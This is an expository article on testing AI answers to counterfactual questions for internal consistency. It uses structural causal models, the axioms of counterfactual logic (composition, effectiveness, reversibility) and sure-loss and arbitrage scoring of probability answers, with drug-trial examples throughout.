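# Using the axioms of counterfactual logic to check AI answers for consistency

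## What a counterfactual question asks and why its answer cannot be looked up

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Doctors ask such questions about treatments, courts ask them about blame, and people now ask AI systems both kinds. No one can look up the correct answer, because the imagined case never happened. A tester can still ask several related questions and check whether the answers could all be true at once. The rules for this check come from probability theory and from counterfactual logic, a short list of axioms about what must hold when someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

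Take one patient. She fell ill, took a drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it?

If a patient took a drug and got better, her medical record can show that outcome. No record can show how she would have fared without the drug, because she took it. We can't observe both the treated and the untreated response in the same case, so we can't observe the treatment's effect on that case. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

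One could withhold the drug the next time she falls ill, but Holland identified two assumptions this requires. Her response must not depend on when someone measures it (temporal stability), and the earlier episode must not have changed her in a way that affects the later one (causal transience). Both assumptions are plausible for a light switch, and people make them without thinking. Holland contrasts this with a fourth grader who spends a year in a new arithmetic programme and can never repeat that year with the standard one. A patient is more like the child, since an illness may leave her immune or weaker. Comparing her with an untreated twin instead assumes that the two would respond alike. Nobody can test any of these assumptions on the case at hand.

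Medicine usually gets round the problem with a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who gets the drug and compare the two groups' average outcomes. This is a good way to find out whether to prescribe the drug. But Holland warned that if the drug's effect varies a lot from person to person, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

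### Writing the question down

To state the question exactly, we need a description of how recovery happens. The standard tool is a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) lists its four parts: the variables the model explains, the background conditions it takes as given, an equation for each explained variable that shows how it depends on other variables and on background conditions, and a probability distribution over the background conditions.

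*Counterfactual harm* (2022) contains a small model that fits the patient's case. Let X be 1 if she takes the drug and 0 if she does not, and let Y be 1 if she recovers and 0 if she does not. Half of all patients are robust, meaning they recover untreated. Independently of that, the drug works on 60% of patients, and the other 40% are resistant to it. Then Y = 1 if the patient is robust, or if X = 1 and she is not resistant. Otherwise Y = 0.

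A unit, written u, is a particular case with all its background conditions. Here the unit is this patient, including whether she is robust and whether she is resistant, which nobody has measured. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a patient's DNA, which affects how well she responds even though the doctor may never see it. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. To model withholding the drug, we replace the equation for X, which describes whatever led her to take the drug, with X = 0. Y_x(u) is the value Y would take in unit u if X were set to x.

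She took the drug, so Y_1(u) is simply what happened, and it equals 1. The question is about Y_0(u). There are four kinds of patient in this model:

| Background conditions | Share of patients | With the drug, Y_1(u) | Without it, Y_0(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, drug works | 30% | recovers | recovers |
| Robust, resistant to drug | 20% | recovers | recovers |
| Not robust, drug works | 30% | recovers | does not recover |
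| Not robust, resistant to drug | 20% | does not recover | does not recover |

Her recovery rules out the last row. In two of the remaining three, she would have recovered without the drug, and in the other, she recovered because of it. Her own record does not narrow it down further.

The model does give a probability that she would have recovered without the drug. Suppose a coin toss in a trial assigned her the drug. Out of every 100 treated patients, 80 recover, and 50 of those 80 are robust, so the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 50/80, or 62.5%. This figure describes everyone who shares her record. Her own Y_0(u) is either 0 or 1, and 62.5% is only the best estimate anyone could make without knowing u. Writers use Y_0, without the u, for the outcome that varies from patient to patient and has a probability, and Y_0(u) for one patient's outcome.

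Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, describes a patient who agreed to a painful dose of serum and wonders what his chances would have been on a lower one. A randomly chosen patient's response to the lower dose is a poor guide to how he would have responded, because people who receive the higher dose may have different needs and dispositions.

### Why data about many patients leave the answer open

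Questions about causes come in three kinds, which *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) illustrates with frozen water pipes. The first kind, such as whether the pipes will freeze again this winter, is one we can answer from past observation. The second kind is about the effect of an action, such as whether the pipes will freeze if we keep the heat on, and we can answer it with an experiment. The third kind is counterfactual, such as whether the pipes would have frozen had we left the heat on, given that it was off and they did freeze.

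The three kinds of question can have very different answers for the same drug. In an example from Bareinboim, Correa and their co-authors, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly prescribe it to people with a natural resistance to the disease, whom it helps. About 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it.

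A perfect trial, then, can answer the second kind of question but not the third. *Counterfactual harm* compares the drug in the table with another that cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an unforeseen allergy. The two drugs look the same in a trial, with 80% of patients recovering on either drug and 50% recovering untreated. But one in ten patients on the second drug would have lived untreated but dies, and this happens to nobody on the first. A patient who recovers on the second drug had a 50% chance of recovering without it, compared with 62.5% for the first.

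Ibeling and Icard give two models that predict the same trial results but differ more in their counterfactual answers. Their variables can be read as drug and recovery, with three equally common kinds of patient. In the first model, the first kind recovers only if treated and the other two recover only if untreated. In the second model, the first kind recovers either way, the second only if untreated, and the third never. In either model, any trial would find that a third of patients recover with the drug and two thirds without it. A patient who had the drug and recovered must be of the first kind. In the first model she would certainly not have recovered without the drug, and in the second she certainly would have.

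*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives exact limits on how far data can narrow down the answer to a counterfactual question. For the trial, where 80% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it, the formulas put the chance that a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway between 37.5% and 62.5%. The upper limit follows because only 50 patients in 100 recover untreated, so at most 50 of the 80 treated recoveries can be people who would have recovered regardless. The lower limit follows because if 80 in 100 recover with the drug and 50 in 100 without it, at least 30 would recover either way. The trial alone cannot determine where in that range the truth lies.

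Sometimes the range narrows to a single value. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who chose to take a drug. A trial found that 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it, which makes the drug look almost harmless. In records of patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users died. Non-users who died were therefore 1.4% of all patients. According to the trial, 1.4% is also the share of all patients who would die without the drug, so none of the users would have died without it. So the drug caused the death of every user who died, including Mr. A. A naive reading of the trial alone would have put the probability that the drug caused his death at 12.5%. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and real data will seldom give an exact answer.

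### Checking answers without knowing them

The limits that Tian and Pearl derived are enough to catch an AI in an error. Suppose someone describes the trial to an AI and asks what share of patients recover with the drug, what share recover without it, and how likely it is that a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway. The AI answers 80%, 50% and 90%. The first and third answers imply that at least 72 in 100 patients (90% of 80) would recover without the drug, but the second answer was only 50. A person can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about the drug.

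This is a consistency check, a set of related questions with a rule that the true answers must satisfy together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the general form in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If the questions stand in some relation P to each other, then the true answers, whatever they are, must stand in some relation Q. (P is a relation here, not a probability.) The tester picks questions for which P holds, collects the AI's answers and checks whether Q holds for them. In their football example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team wins the cup without doing so. For the patient, P is that all three questions concern the same trial, the same outcome and assignment by coin toss. Q is that the first answer times the third is no larger than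 the second. The axioms of counterfactual logic supply more such relations.

A violation is a set of answers that breaks the rule. It proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. With 80%, 50% and 90%, if untreated patients really recover 75% of the time, the 50% is wrong and the 90% may be right. Passing any number of checks does not prove that the answers are free of errors, and Fluri and colleagues state explicitly that finding no violations does not mean there are no bugs.

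The proof's assumptions fail more easily for counterfactual questions than for football forecasts. One assumption is that a true answer exists. A forecast will have one in time, but Y_0(u) has one only if the patient's background conditions fix how she would have fared, as a structural causal model assumes. Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that such statements mean much, and anyone who shares this doubt will not accept that the AI got anything wrong.

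The questions must also be related in the way the tester assumes. Holland notes that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "Without the drug" might mean no treatment at all, or it might mean the older drug the hospital would otherwise have used. If the AI interprets the phrase one way in one question and the other way in the next, its answers can conflict even though each is correct under its own interpretation. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, and they accept that they will find fewer errors as a result. They still concede that some of their rewording may have changed the meaning of the questions.

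Chance can also make an AI's answers break a rule, because many AI systems give different answers to the same question on different runs. Averaging over several runs reduces this effect, but an AI that often contradicts itself by chance is still too unreliable for serious decisions.

Consistency checking can reveal errors even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. Fluri and colleagues proposed it for systems that outperform the people checking them, and used it to find contradictions in the outputs of both chess engines and language models. It also suits counterfactual questions, because no one, however expert, can look up what would have happened.

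But suppose the AI had answered that 80% of patients recover with treatment, 20% recover without it, and 10% of those who recover with treatment would have recovered anyway. These answers are consistent. Of 100 treated patients, 80 recover and 8 of them would have recovered anyway, which is fewer than the 20 who would recover untreated. In the trial, though, 50% of untreated patients recover, so the AI passes the check while badly overrating the drug. Anyone relying on such checks therefore needs to know how much of the error in a set of answers they catch. It is harder to find out whether more checks, or better-chosen ones, would have caught this AI's error, or whether a system's wrong answers can be consistent enough to pass every check.

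## The axioms of counterfactual logic and what each one forbids

The patient in the last section took the drug and recovered. A second patient went without it, her fever stayed up, and she did not recover. Someone can ask an AI many yes/no questions about her. Would her fever have fallen if she had taken the drug? Would she have recovered? What if someone had brought the fever down without giving her the drug? Most combinations of answers are impossible, and the axioms separate the possible combinations from the rest. They apply to one patient at a time and need no trial data. (Probabilities bring in further rules, which build on these.)

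X and Y still stand for taking the drug and recovering. Let W be 1 if the fever falls and 0 if it stays up. Y_{x,w}(u) is the value Y would take in unit u if someone set X to x and W to w. Y(u), with no subscript, is the value Y actually took, which for this patient is 0. The answers being compared must all be about the same unit, because answers about two different patients can differ without contradiction.

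The proofs below rest on two assumptions that Galles and Pearl (1997) build into their definition of a causal model in *Axioms of causal relevance*. The first is that an intervention leaves the equations of the other variables unchanged. The second is that the equations have exactly one solution for every unit after every intervention.

### One value for each variable

Definiteness requires every variable to take at least one of its possible values, whichever variables are set. Uniqueness requires it to take at most one. So if Y is binary, Y_x(u) is either 1 or 0, never both. Both rules follow from the assumption that the equations have a single solution, since a solution gives each variable one value. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000) later renamed uniqueness "equality" because the rule does not itself guarantee that the equations have only one solution.

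We can test these rules by asking an AI "Had she taken the drug, would she have recovered?" and, separately, "Had she taken the drug, would she have failed to recover?" The answers violate uniqueness if both are yes and definiteness if both are no.

People say no to both questions when they think either outcome was possible, and an AI may do the same. In a structural causal model, though, one of the two outcomes would have happened, even if nobody knows which. A tester who wants to apply definiteness should therefore let the AI answer "I don't know" and record that separately from "no".

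### Effectiveness

Effectiveness is the rule that if X is set to x, then X has the value x. In symbols, X_{x,w}(u) = x for any values w that other variables are set to at the same time. The rule holds because the intervention replaces the equation for X with "X = x", which any solution must satisfy.

An AI is unlikely to break this rule in simple cases, for example by claiming that a patient who had been given the drug would not have had it. Violations are more likely when a question combines two conditions that don't usually occur together, such as "If she had taken the drug and someone had kept her fever up, would her fever have fallen?" An AI that reasons from the fact that the drug lowers fevers will say yes, but the answer must be no because one of the conditions is that her fever was kept up.

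Researchers also apply effectiveness to image generators that produce counterfactual pictures, such as the same image with one attribute changed. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) defines effectiveness to mean that an ideal predictor, given the new image, would find the attribute at the requested value. No ideal predictor exists, so researchers train a second model to predict the attribute instead, according to *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025). A low score can therefore come from the predictor's errors rather than the generator's. Yes/no questions avoid this problem because the question itself contains the correct answer.

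### Composition

Composition is the rule that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. In symbols:

If W_x(u) = w and Y_x(u) = y, then Y_{x,w}(u) = y.

To see why it holds, suppose someone sets X to x. The equations then have one solution, in which W = w and Y = y. If we also replace the equation for W with "W = w", the old solution still satisfies every equation, because the others haven't changed and W was already w. The new equations also have only one solution, so this must be it, and Y is still y.

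Three questions are enough to break the rule. An AI that answers them as follows has contradicted itself:

- Had she taken the drug, would her fever have fallen? Yes.
- Had she taken the drug, would she have recovered? Yes.
- Had she taken the drug and had someone also made sure that her fever fell, would she have recovered? No.

The AI has said that the drug alone would have brought the fever down. Forcing the fever down as well would change nothing, so the third answer has to match the second.

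The pattern yes, no, yes is also impossible. Suppose that with the drug, her fever would have fallen but she would not have recovered. Composition then implies that she would not have recovered if she had been given the drug and her fever had been lowered, and uniqueness rules out the opposite answer. I expect this second mistake to be more tempting, because lowering the fever sounds like extra help even when the drug has already lowered it.

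If the first answer is no, composition doesn't constrain the other two, and the tester has to ask a fourth question, whether she would have recovered if she had taken the drug and someone had kept her fever up. One of the two questions in which someone controls her fever always describes what would have happened anyway. Composition and uniqueness rule out 8 of the 16 ways to answer all four questions.

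Composition also applies when nobody has set any variable beforehand. Without x, the rule is that if W(u) = w and Y(u) = y, then Y_w(u) = y. W can be any variable, including the drug. Our patient went without the drug and did not recover, so X(u) = 0 and Y(u) = 0. Composition then gives Y_0(u) = 0, meaning that she would not have recovered if someone had made sure she went without the drug. We used the same step in the last section when we took the first patient's Y_1(u) to be the outcome that actually occurred.

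This special case ties counterfactual answers to the factual record. An AI violates it if it reads her record and then claims that she would have recovered had the doctor withheld the drug. Here the tester knows which of the two conflicting answers is wrong, because the record contains the correct one. In the image work, the same case requires a model to return the original picture when the user asks for no change, and researchers measure how much the returned picture differs from the original.

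### Reversibility and feedback

So far, the drug could affect the fever and the fever could affect recovery, but not the reverse. Price and quantity, however, can affect each other. Galles and Pearl use a standard pair of equations from economics, in which the quantity people buy depends on the price and their income, and the price depends on the quantity and on wages. With income and wages fixed, a simple version is quantity = 130 − 10 × price and price = 1 + quantity ÷ 20. Only a price of 5 and a quantity of 80 satisfy both equations.

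Reversibility concerns loops of this kind:

If Y_{x,w}(u) = y and W_{x,y}(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y.

In the market, suppose an AI answers yes to both "Had the government fixed the price at 5, would people have bought 80?" and "Had a quota fixed the quantity at 80, would the price have been 5?" It then answers no to "With no price control and no quota, would people have bought 80?" These answers break the rule. A price control replaces the price equation and leaves the demand equation alone, so the first answer implies that 5 and 80 satisfy the demand equation. A quota does the reverse, so the second implies that they satisfy the price equation. The pair therefore solves the whole system, which has only one solution, so people would have bought 80 with no price control and no quota.

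If the model has more variables, the argument needs another step, which Halpern supplies. The solutions under the price control and under the quota must also give every other variable the same value, because both solve the equations with price and quantity set together, and those equations have only one solution.

The assumption of a single solution matters more for reversibility than for composition. Galles and Pearl give a pair of equations that violates this assumption, which can be read as describing two shops. Each shop opens on Sunday if the other does or if there is a festival. On a Sunday without a festival, both could be open or both closed, and either state would last. Suppose both are closed. If the first had been open, the second would have been too, and vice versa, yet neither is open. All three answers are true, but together they violate reversibility.

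Galles and Pearl exclude such cases, arguing that when a system has several resting states, the model has left something out, such as what the shops did the week before. A tester who wants to score reversibility therefore first has to establish that the system can settle in only one way. Bank runs and price wars are bad test cases for this axiom, as are many of the feedback examples that come to mind first.

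Halpern proves a weaker rule that holds even when there are several solutions. Roughly, if setting W = w *could* lead to Y = y, and setting Y = y *could* lead to W = w, with every other variable coming out the same in both cases, then both values could have come about with neither variable set. The shops obey this rule, since both could have been open. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) shows that even the weaker rule can fail once a model covers more than one possible situation. For example, exactly one of two unconnected lamps is on, and nobody knows which. Had someone switched on the left lamp, both might have been on, and the same goes for the right. But we know that they are not both on. The rule fails because the first "might" depends on the right lamp already being on, and the second depends on the left lamp already being on, which are two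 different possible situations.

The rule also requires Y and W to be different variables. If they are the same, the rule becomes "had someone made her recover, she would have recovered, so she recovers anyway", which is false for every patient who stayed ill. In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, Halpern (2018) notes that neither he nor Galles and Pearl had stated this restriction. A program that generates questions by filling in variable names at random has to exclude this case, or it will report violations that are not there. *CausalProfiler* (2025), which describes a generator of synthetic test problems for causal machine learning, includes the restriction and checks the axioms against randomly sampled causal models.

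Without feedback loops, reversibility follows from the other rules. Suppose that, with X set to x throughout, setting W to w gives Y = y and setting Y to y gives W = w. Reversibility then implies that Y = y when neither W nor Y is set. Without a loop, at least one of Y and W has no effect on the other. If W has no effect on Y, then Y is y whether or not W is set. If Y has no effect on W, then W is already w when neither is set. By composition, setting W to w then doesn't change Y, so Y is y without that setting too.

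### Ruling out loops

Halpern's acyclicity axiom rules out feedback. Here, one variable affects another if, in some unit and under some setting of the remaining variables, changing the first changes the second. Under the axiom, no chain of effects, however long, can lead back to the variable it started from. For example, if A affects B and B affects C, then C does not affect A.

Checking pairs of variables is not enough to rule out loops. Halpern gives an example with three variables, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. Each variable is 2 if the next one is 1, and 0 otherwise, with the first variable following the last. No two variables both affect each other, and the equations have exactly one solution under every intervention, but the three variables together form a loop. Pairwise checks can miss longer loops in the same way.

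Acyclicity is the only axiom that answers about two different patients can break together, because the definition of "affects" covers every unit. An AI breaks it by claiming that sleeplessness would have made one patient depressed and that depression would have made another sleepless, though a doctor might agree with both claims. Adding dates to the variables usually solves the problem. Halpern points out that one can replace each variable with a series of variables, one for each moment, where earlier values affect later ones. Monday's sleep then affects Tuesday's mood, which affects Tuesday night's sleep, and there is no loop. For a tester, this is the easiest way to make sure that the simpler set of rules applies.

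### Why no further rules are needed

A set of axioms is sound for a class of models if everything that follows from the axioms is true in every model of that class, so violating them is a real error as long as the assumptions hold. The set is complete if everything true in all those models follows from the axioms, so no rule is missing from the list.

Galles and Pearl, in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), claimed both properties for composition and effectiveness in models without feedback. Halpern accepted the result with two corrections. First, it holds only for models that share a causal order of the variables, given in advance. Second, Galles and Pearl's formal language could join answers only with "and", so it could not express definiteness, which needs "or", or uniqueness, which needs "not", though they relied on both rules.

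This sounds like a technicality, but it makes a difference to anyone who runs a test. Suppose an AI answers three questions:

- Had she taken the drug, would she have recovered? Yes.
- Had she taken the drug and had someone brought her fever down, would she have recovered? No.
- Had she taken the drug and had someone kept her fever up, would she have recovered? No.

No single answer violates an axiom, and neither does any pair. Composition does not apply directly, because it depends on what her fever would have done on the drug, and the AI was not asked that. But her fever would have either fallen or stayed up, and in both cases composition implies that the answer to the first question is no. The contradiction emerges only from considering both cases together, so a program that checks each axiom separately for answers that fit its pattern would miss it.

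Halpern's result covers models without a fixed order. For models without feedback, the complete list of axioms is definiteness, uniqueness, effectiveness, composition and acyclicity, together with ordinary logic. For models that may contain feedback but always have exactly one solution, reversibility replaces acyclicity. He also gives a longer list for models whose equations may have several solutions or none.

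Halpern's proof shows how to build a causal model out of the answers. Our patient example has three yes/no variables. For each one, there are nine ways to set or leave alone the other two, which makes 27 questions whose answers don't already follow from effectiveness. In 12 of them, both of the other variables are set, and he uses the answers to those 12 as the model's equations. For example, the answer to "had she taken the drug and had someone kept her fever up, would she have recovered?" becomes the entry in the recovery equation for X = 1 and W = 0.

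Suppose that, according to the 12 answers, she goes without the drug whatever happens to her fever and her recovery, her fever falls if and only if she takes the drug, and she recovers if and only if her fever falls. Solving these as equations gives the other 15 answers. With no variable set, she goes without the drug, her fever stays up and she does not recover, as in her record. If she is given the drug, her fever falls and she recovers. If someone had brought down her fever, she would have recovered without the drug. If the AI gives a different answer to any of these 15 questions, its answers violate at least one axiom. The general proof uses composition to show that the answers solve the equations and reversibility to show that there is no other solution.

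In the same construction, there are about 134 million ways to answer the 27 yes/no questions, but 12 of the answers determine the rest, so the axioms allow at most 4,096 of those ways.

So if the answers to a finite set of questions obey all the axioms, some causal model produces exactly those answers. "Obey" has to mean that the unasked questions could also be answered without breaking an axiom, as the example of the three answers shows. No further test based on logic alone can fault such answers, because it would also have to fault a possible causal model. That model need not resemble any real patient. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* warns that scores on these axioms are useful for diagnosis but are no evidence of causal validity. Wrong models that satisfy the axioms are a separate problem.

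A tester who knows something about the case can add tests. If a patient could have taken the drug only on Monday, then bringing down her fever on Wednesday cannot change whether she took it, and an AI that claims otherwise is wrong. This test uses the fixed causal order of Galles and Pearl, which here comes from the dates and could not be derived from logic alone.

Halpern proves that an AI cannot justify an inconsistent set of answers by appealing to a factor that nobody mentioned, as long as the equations always have exactly one solution. If the answers mention 3 variables out of 100 and no model of those 3 fits them, then no model of all 100 does either, because the equations for the 3 variables can account for the influence of the rest. He also shows that deciding whether some model without feedback fits a set of answers is NP-complete when the number of variables can grow, which means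 that no known method stays fast as the problem gets larger. With only a few variables, a program can try every possible model, so several small question sets, each checked completely, are easier to handle than one big one.

### Whose rules these are

Philosophers had a logic of counterfactuals before anyone wrote these axioms down. In David Lewis's 1973 account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. It uses no equations or interventions. If the two approaches led to different rules, an AI that failed a test based on one could reasonably claim to be following the other.

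Galles and Pearl argued in 1998 that without feedback there is no conflict with Lewis's logic, since composition and effectiveness hold there too. Reversibility does not hold in Lewis's logic, as a small counterexample in Halpern's 2018 paper shows. We can retell it with our patient, who in the actual world has no drug, no fall in fever and no recovery. Suppose that in the closest other world she takes the drug and nothing else changes, and in the next closest she takes the drug, her fever falls and she recovers. Then if she had taken the drug, her fever would not have fallen. If she had taken the drug and her fever had fallen, she would have recovered. If she had taken the drug and recovered, her fever would have fallen. Reversibility forbids these three answers together, but Lewis's logic allows them. They sound natural because people hear "if she had recovered" as a clue that her fever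 must have fallen, which is not the interventionist reading of "if".

There is also disagreement in the other direction. Three guests are invited to a party. Ann comes only if Cat does and Bob doesn't, Bob comes only if Ann does and Cat doesn't, and Cat comes only if Bob does and Ann doesn't. Without intervention, none of them comes. If Ann had come, Bob would have come but not Cat. If Bob had come, Cat would have come but not Ann. If Cat had come, Ann would have come but not Bob. Halpern proves that equations like these have exactly one solution no matter which variables are fixed or at what values, so these three answers satisfy every axiom on the list for models with feedback.

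Suppose that if Ann came, Bob would come and Cat would not, that if Bob came, Cat would come, and that if Cat came, Ann would come. In Lewis's logic these three statements cannot all be true. Consider the closest world in which at least one of the three people comes, and suppose that Ann comes in it. It is then also the closest world in which Ann comes, so Bob is there and Cat is not. But since Bob is there, it is also the closest world in which Bob comes, so Cat is there, which is a contradiction. Starting with Bob or Cat leads to the same contradiction.

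So with feedback, neither logic contains the other. Without feedback, Halpern shows that causal models correspond exactly to a particular class of Lewis's structures, and the same statements are true in both. Galles and Pearl were therefore right about this case in a sense, but their argument was faulty. They had set aside one of Lewis's axioms because it deals with suppositions such as "if A or B were the case", which causal models have no obvious way to express. Halpern found that proving a statement with no "or" in it sometimes requires such a rule, as in the party example, which can only be ruled out by a step through "if Ann or Bob or Cat had come".

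He doubts that the disagreement over feedback matters much in practice, because he knows of no interesting real situation that needs a model with loops whose equations always have exactly one solution. He suspects that such models represent causation poorly. The market looks like a counterexample, but his formal results assume that each variable has finitely many possible values. He also suggests that adding time to the model would often remove the loop.

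Definiteness is the axiom that Lewis would contest. He allows several worlds to be equally close, so if the patient recovers in one of the closest worlds and not in another, "she would have recovered" and "she would not have recovered" are both false. An AI that answers no to both questions can therefore appeal to Lewis. Definiteness does hold in Robert Stalnaker's 1968 version of the theory, which assumes a single closest world. An AI that violates composition cannot appeal to either theory. In both, the actual world is the closest world to itself, so the special case of composition that ties answers to the factual record still holds.

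## Testing and scoring a set of probability answers

So far the AI has answered yes or no about one patient. More often it will give a probability, such as a 70% chance that a patient like her would recover on the drug. The axioms contain no percentages, but they still limit the answer, because 70% means 70 of every 100 such patients, and the axioms must hold for each patient.

### Spreading patients over response types

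A response type is a patient's pattern of outcomes under every setting. With one drug and one outcome there are four types: some patients recover either way, some only if treated, some only if untreated, and some in neither case. Every patient has exactly one type by the axioms of definiteness and uniqueness, so the shares of patients in the four types add up to 100%. A set of probability answers is coherent if some division of patients among the types would produce every answer in the set.

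Suppose an AI estimates that 70% of patients would recover if treated, 30% would recover if untreated, and 35% would recover only if treated. The 70% includes both patients who recover only if treated and patients who recover either way, so 35% must recover either way. But everyone who recovers either way is among the 30% who recover if untreated. The estimates are inconsistent because they imply that minus 5% of patients would recover only if untreated.

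To find which third answers would have been consistent, let b be the share of people who recover only if treated. Then 70% − b recover with or without treatment, 30% − (70% − b) = b − 40% recover only if untreated, and the remaining 70% − b never recover. None of these shares can be negative, so b must lie between 40% and 70%. The drug harms nobody if b is 40%, and prevents recovery in all 30% who would have recovered without it if b is 70%.

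This example needed only the rule that each patient has one outcome per setting. Composition becomes relevant with a third variable. Suppose the AI estimates that 70% of patients would recover on the drug, 50% would recover on the drug if someone also brought their fever down, and 10% would recover on the drug if someone kept their fever up. Probability theory alone allows these numbers because they describe three different events. But under composition, forcing a patient's fever to do what it would have done on the drug anyway doesn't change whether the patient recovers. Since each patient's fever would either fall or stay up on the drug, every patient who recovers on the drug also recovers in at least one of the other two cases. At most 50% + 10% = 60% of patients can therefore recover on the drug, which contradicts the estimate of 70%.

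Composition also links the percentages to what actually happened. Anyone who took the drug and recovered would recover if given it. If the AI believes that 75% of all patients took the drug and recovered, it can't consistently believe that only 70% would recover if everyone took it.

### Bets that lose for certain

We can turn the contradiction in the first example into money. For each statement, imagine a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true of a patient picked at random and 0 otherwise. The AI's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell the ticket. A bettor buys "recovers only if treated" at 0.35, sells "recovers if treated" at 0.70 and buys "recovers if untreated" at 0.30. Here are the bettor's gains and losses:

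| Patient's response type | "Only if treated", bought at 0.35 | "If treated", sold at 0.70 | "If untreated", bought at 0.30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | −0.35 | −0.30 | +0.70 | +0.05 |
| Recovers only if treated | +0.65 | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| Recovers only if untreated | −0.35 | +0.70 | +0.70 | +1.05 |
| Never recovers | −0.35 | +0.70 | −0.30 | +0.05 |

The bettor gains at least 0.05 whoever the patient is, and the AI loses the same amount. This sure loss is called a Dutch book.

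The AI loses under all four response types, so the argument requires only that the patient has one of them. It holds even though nobody could settle the first ticket.

A sure loss proves that a set of answers is incoherent, and if no sure loss is possible, the answers are coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on this result, a theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti proved that, for a finite list of events with stated probabilities, some probability distribution gives every event its stated probability if and only if no combination of bets at those prices loses money in every state of the world.

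One direction is easy to prove. If some distribution fits the answers, then each ticket is worth its price on average under that distribution. Any combination of bets then breaks even on average, so it can't make money in every state.

For the other direction, we can plot each response type as a point with three coordinates, one for each statement ("if treated", "if untreated", "only if treated"), using 1 for true and 0 for false. A patient who recovers either way is at (1, 1, 0), and the other types are at (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Every coherent set of answers is a weighted average of these four points, so the coherent answers fill a solid with the points as its corners. The AI's answers, (0.70, 0.30, 0.35), are just outside it. Whenever a point lies outside such a solid, a plane separates the two, and the plane's tilt determines how much the bettor should stake on each ticket.

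### The sure-loss program

A bettor who can win 0.05 can also win 5 by buying a hundred times as many tickets, so the size of a sure loss means nothing without a limit on the stakes. Andrews limits the total stake to 1. The score is then

L(p) is the maximum, over all stakes b whose absolute values add up to at most 1, of the minimum, over all states ω, of Σ b_i × (1_i(ω) − p_i), where 1_i(ω) is 1 if event i is true in ω and 0 otherwise.

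The bettor chooses the stakes that make the worst possible result as good as it can be. Here p_i is the AI's probability for event i, and a negative stake means selling. In our example, the best stakes are a third of a unit on each of the three tickets, so the score is 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.0167. At least one of the AI's answers must therefore be wrong by that much or more. Coherent answers score 0.

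This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Solving time grows polynomially with the number of events and states, so doubling both multiplies it by a fixed factor.

Andrews describes the method for ordinary events, such as rain in Boston and in New York, where the states are the possible combinations of weather. For counterfactual questions, the tester has to use the response types as the states and list only those that obey the axioms. If the list also included types that break composition, the program would not flag the 70%, 50% and 10% in the fever example as inconsistent.

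The program should also cover all the answers about a case at once. Suppose the AI keeps its first two answers (70% recover if treated, 30% if untreated) but adds that 50% recover only if treated and 20% only if untreated. Any three of these answers are coherent, but all four together are not. The difference between the first two must equal the difference between the last two, and here the differences are 40 and 30 points. A tester who checked the answers three at a time would miss this, whereas the full program gives a score of 0.025.

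Andrews points out that when all the answers are in the program and it returns 0, no other test of the same answers can find a logical inconsistency in them. He also suggests giving the AI a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, and testing consistency only within that role. It isn't clear that an AI playing two different experts should give answers that agree.

### Scoring small probabilities

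An AI might give a 50% chance that a patient would recover on the drug and a 60% chance that she would not, or it might give 89% and 1%. The first pair adds up to 110% and the second to 90%, so each is 10 points away from 100%. The sure-loss program gives each pair a score of 0.05.

Many people would consider the second pair worse. If 89% of patients recover, 11% do not, and the AI has just put that figure at 1%, which is a very different risk for someone deciding whether to take the drug. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of the earlier scores that Fluri and colleagues used, most of which were linear, and propose two scores of their own.

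The first is the arbitrage metric. It also measures a guaranteed profit, but limits that profit by assuming that prices move with each trade, rather than by capping the stakes. The AI's probabilities are the opening prices of a market maker that follows a logarithmic rule. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to q earns ln q − ln p if the statement turns out true, and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it turns out false. The score is the worst-case total when the trader picks new prices to maximize it.

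For the answers of 50% and 60%, the trader moves the first price down to about 0.449 and the second to about 0.551, so that they add up to 1. If the patient would recover, the trader loses 0.106 on the first statement and gains 0.117 on the second. If she would not, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 in both cases.

For a statement with probability P and its negation with probability N, this works out as

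score = −2 ln( √(P(1 − N)) + √((1 − P)N) ).

The formula gives about 0.010 for (0.5, 0.6) and about 0.057 for (0.89, 0.01), more than five times as much. The trader raises the 1% to only 3.4%, but this more than triples the probability, and the trader's profit under the logarithmic rule depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

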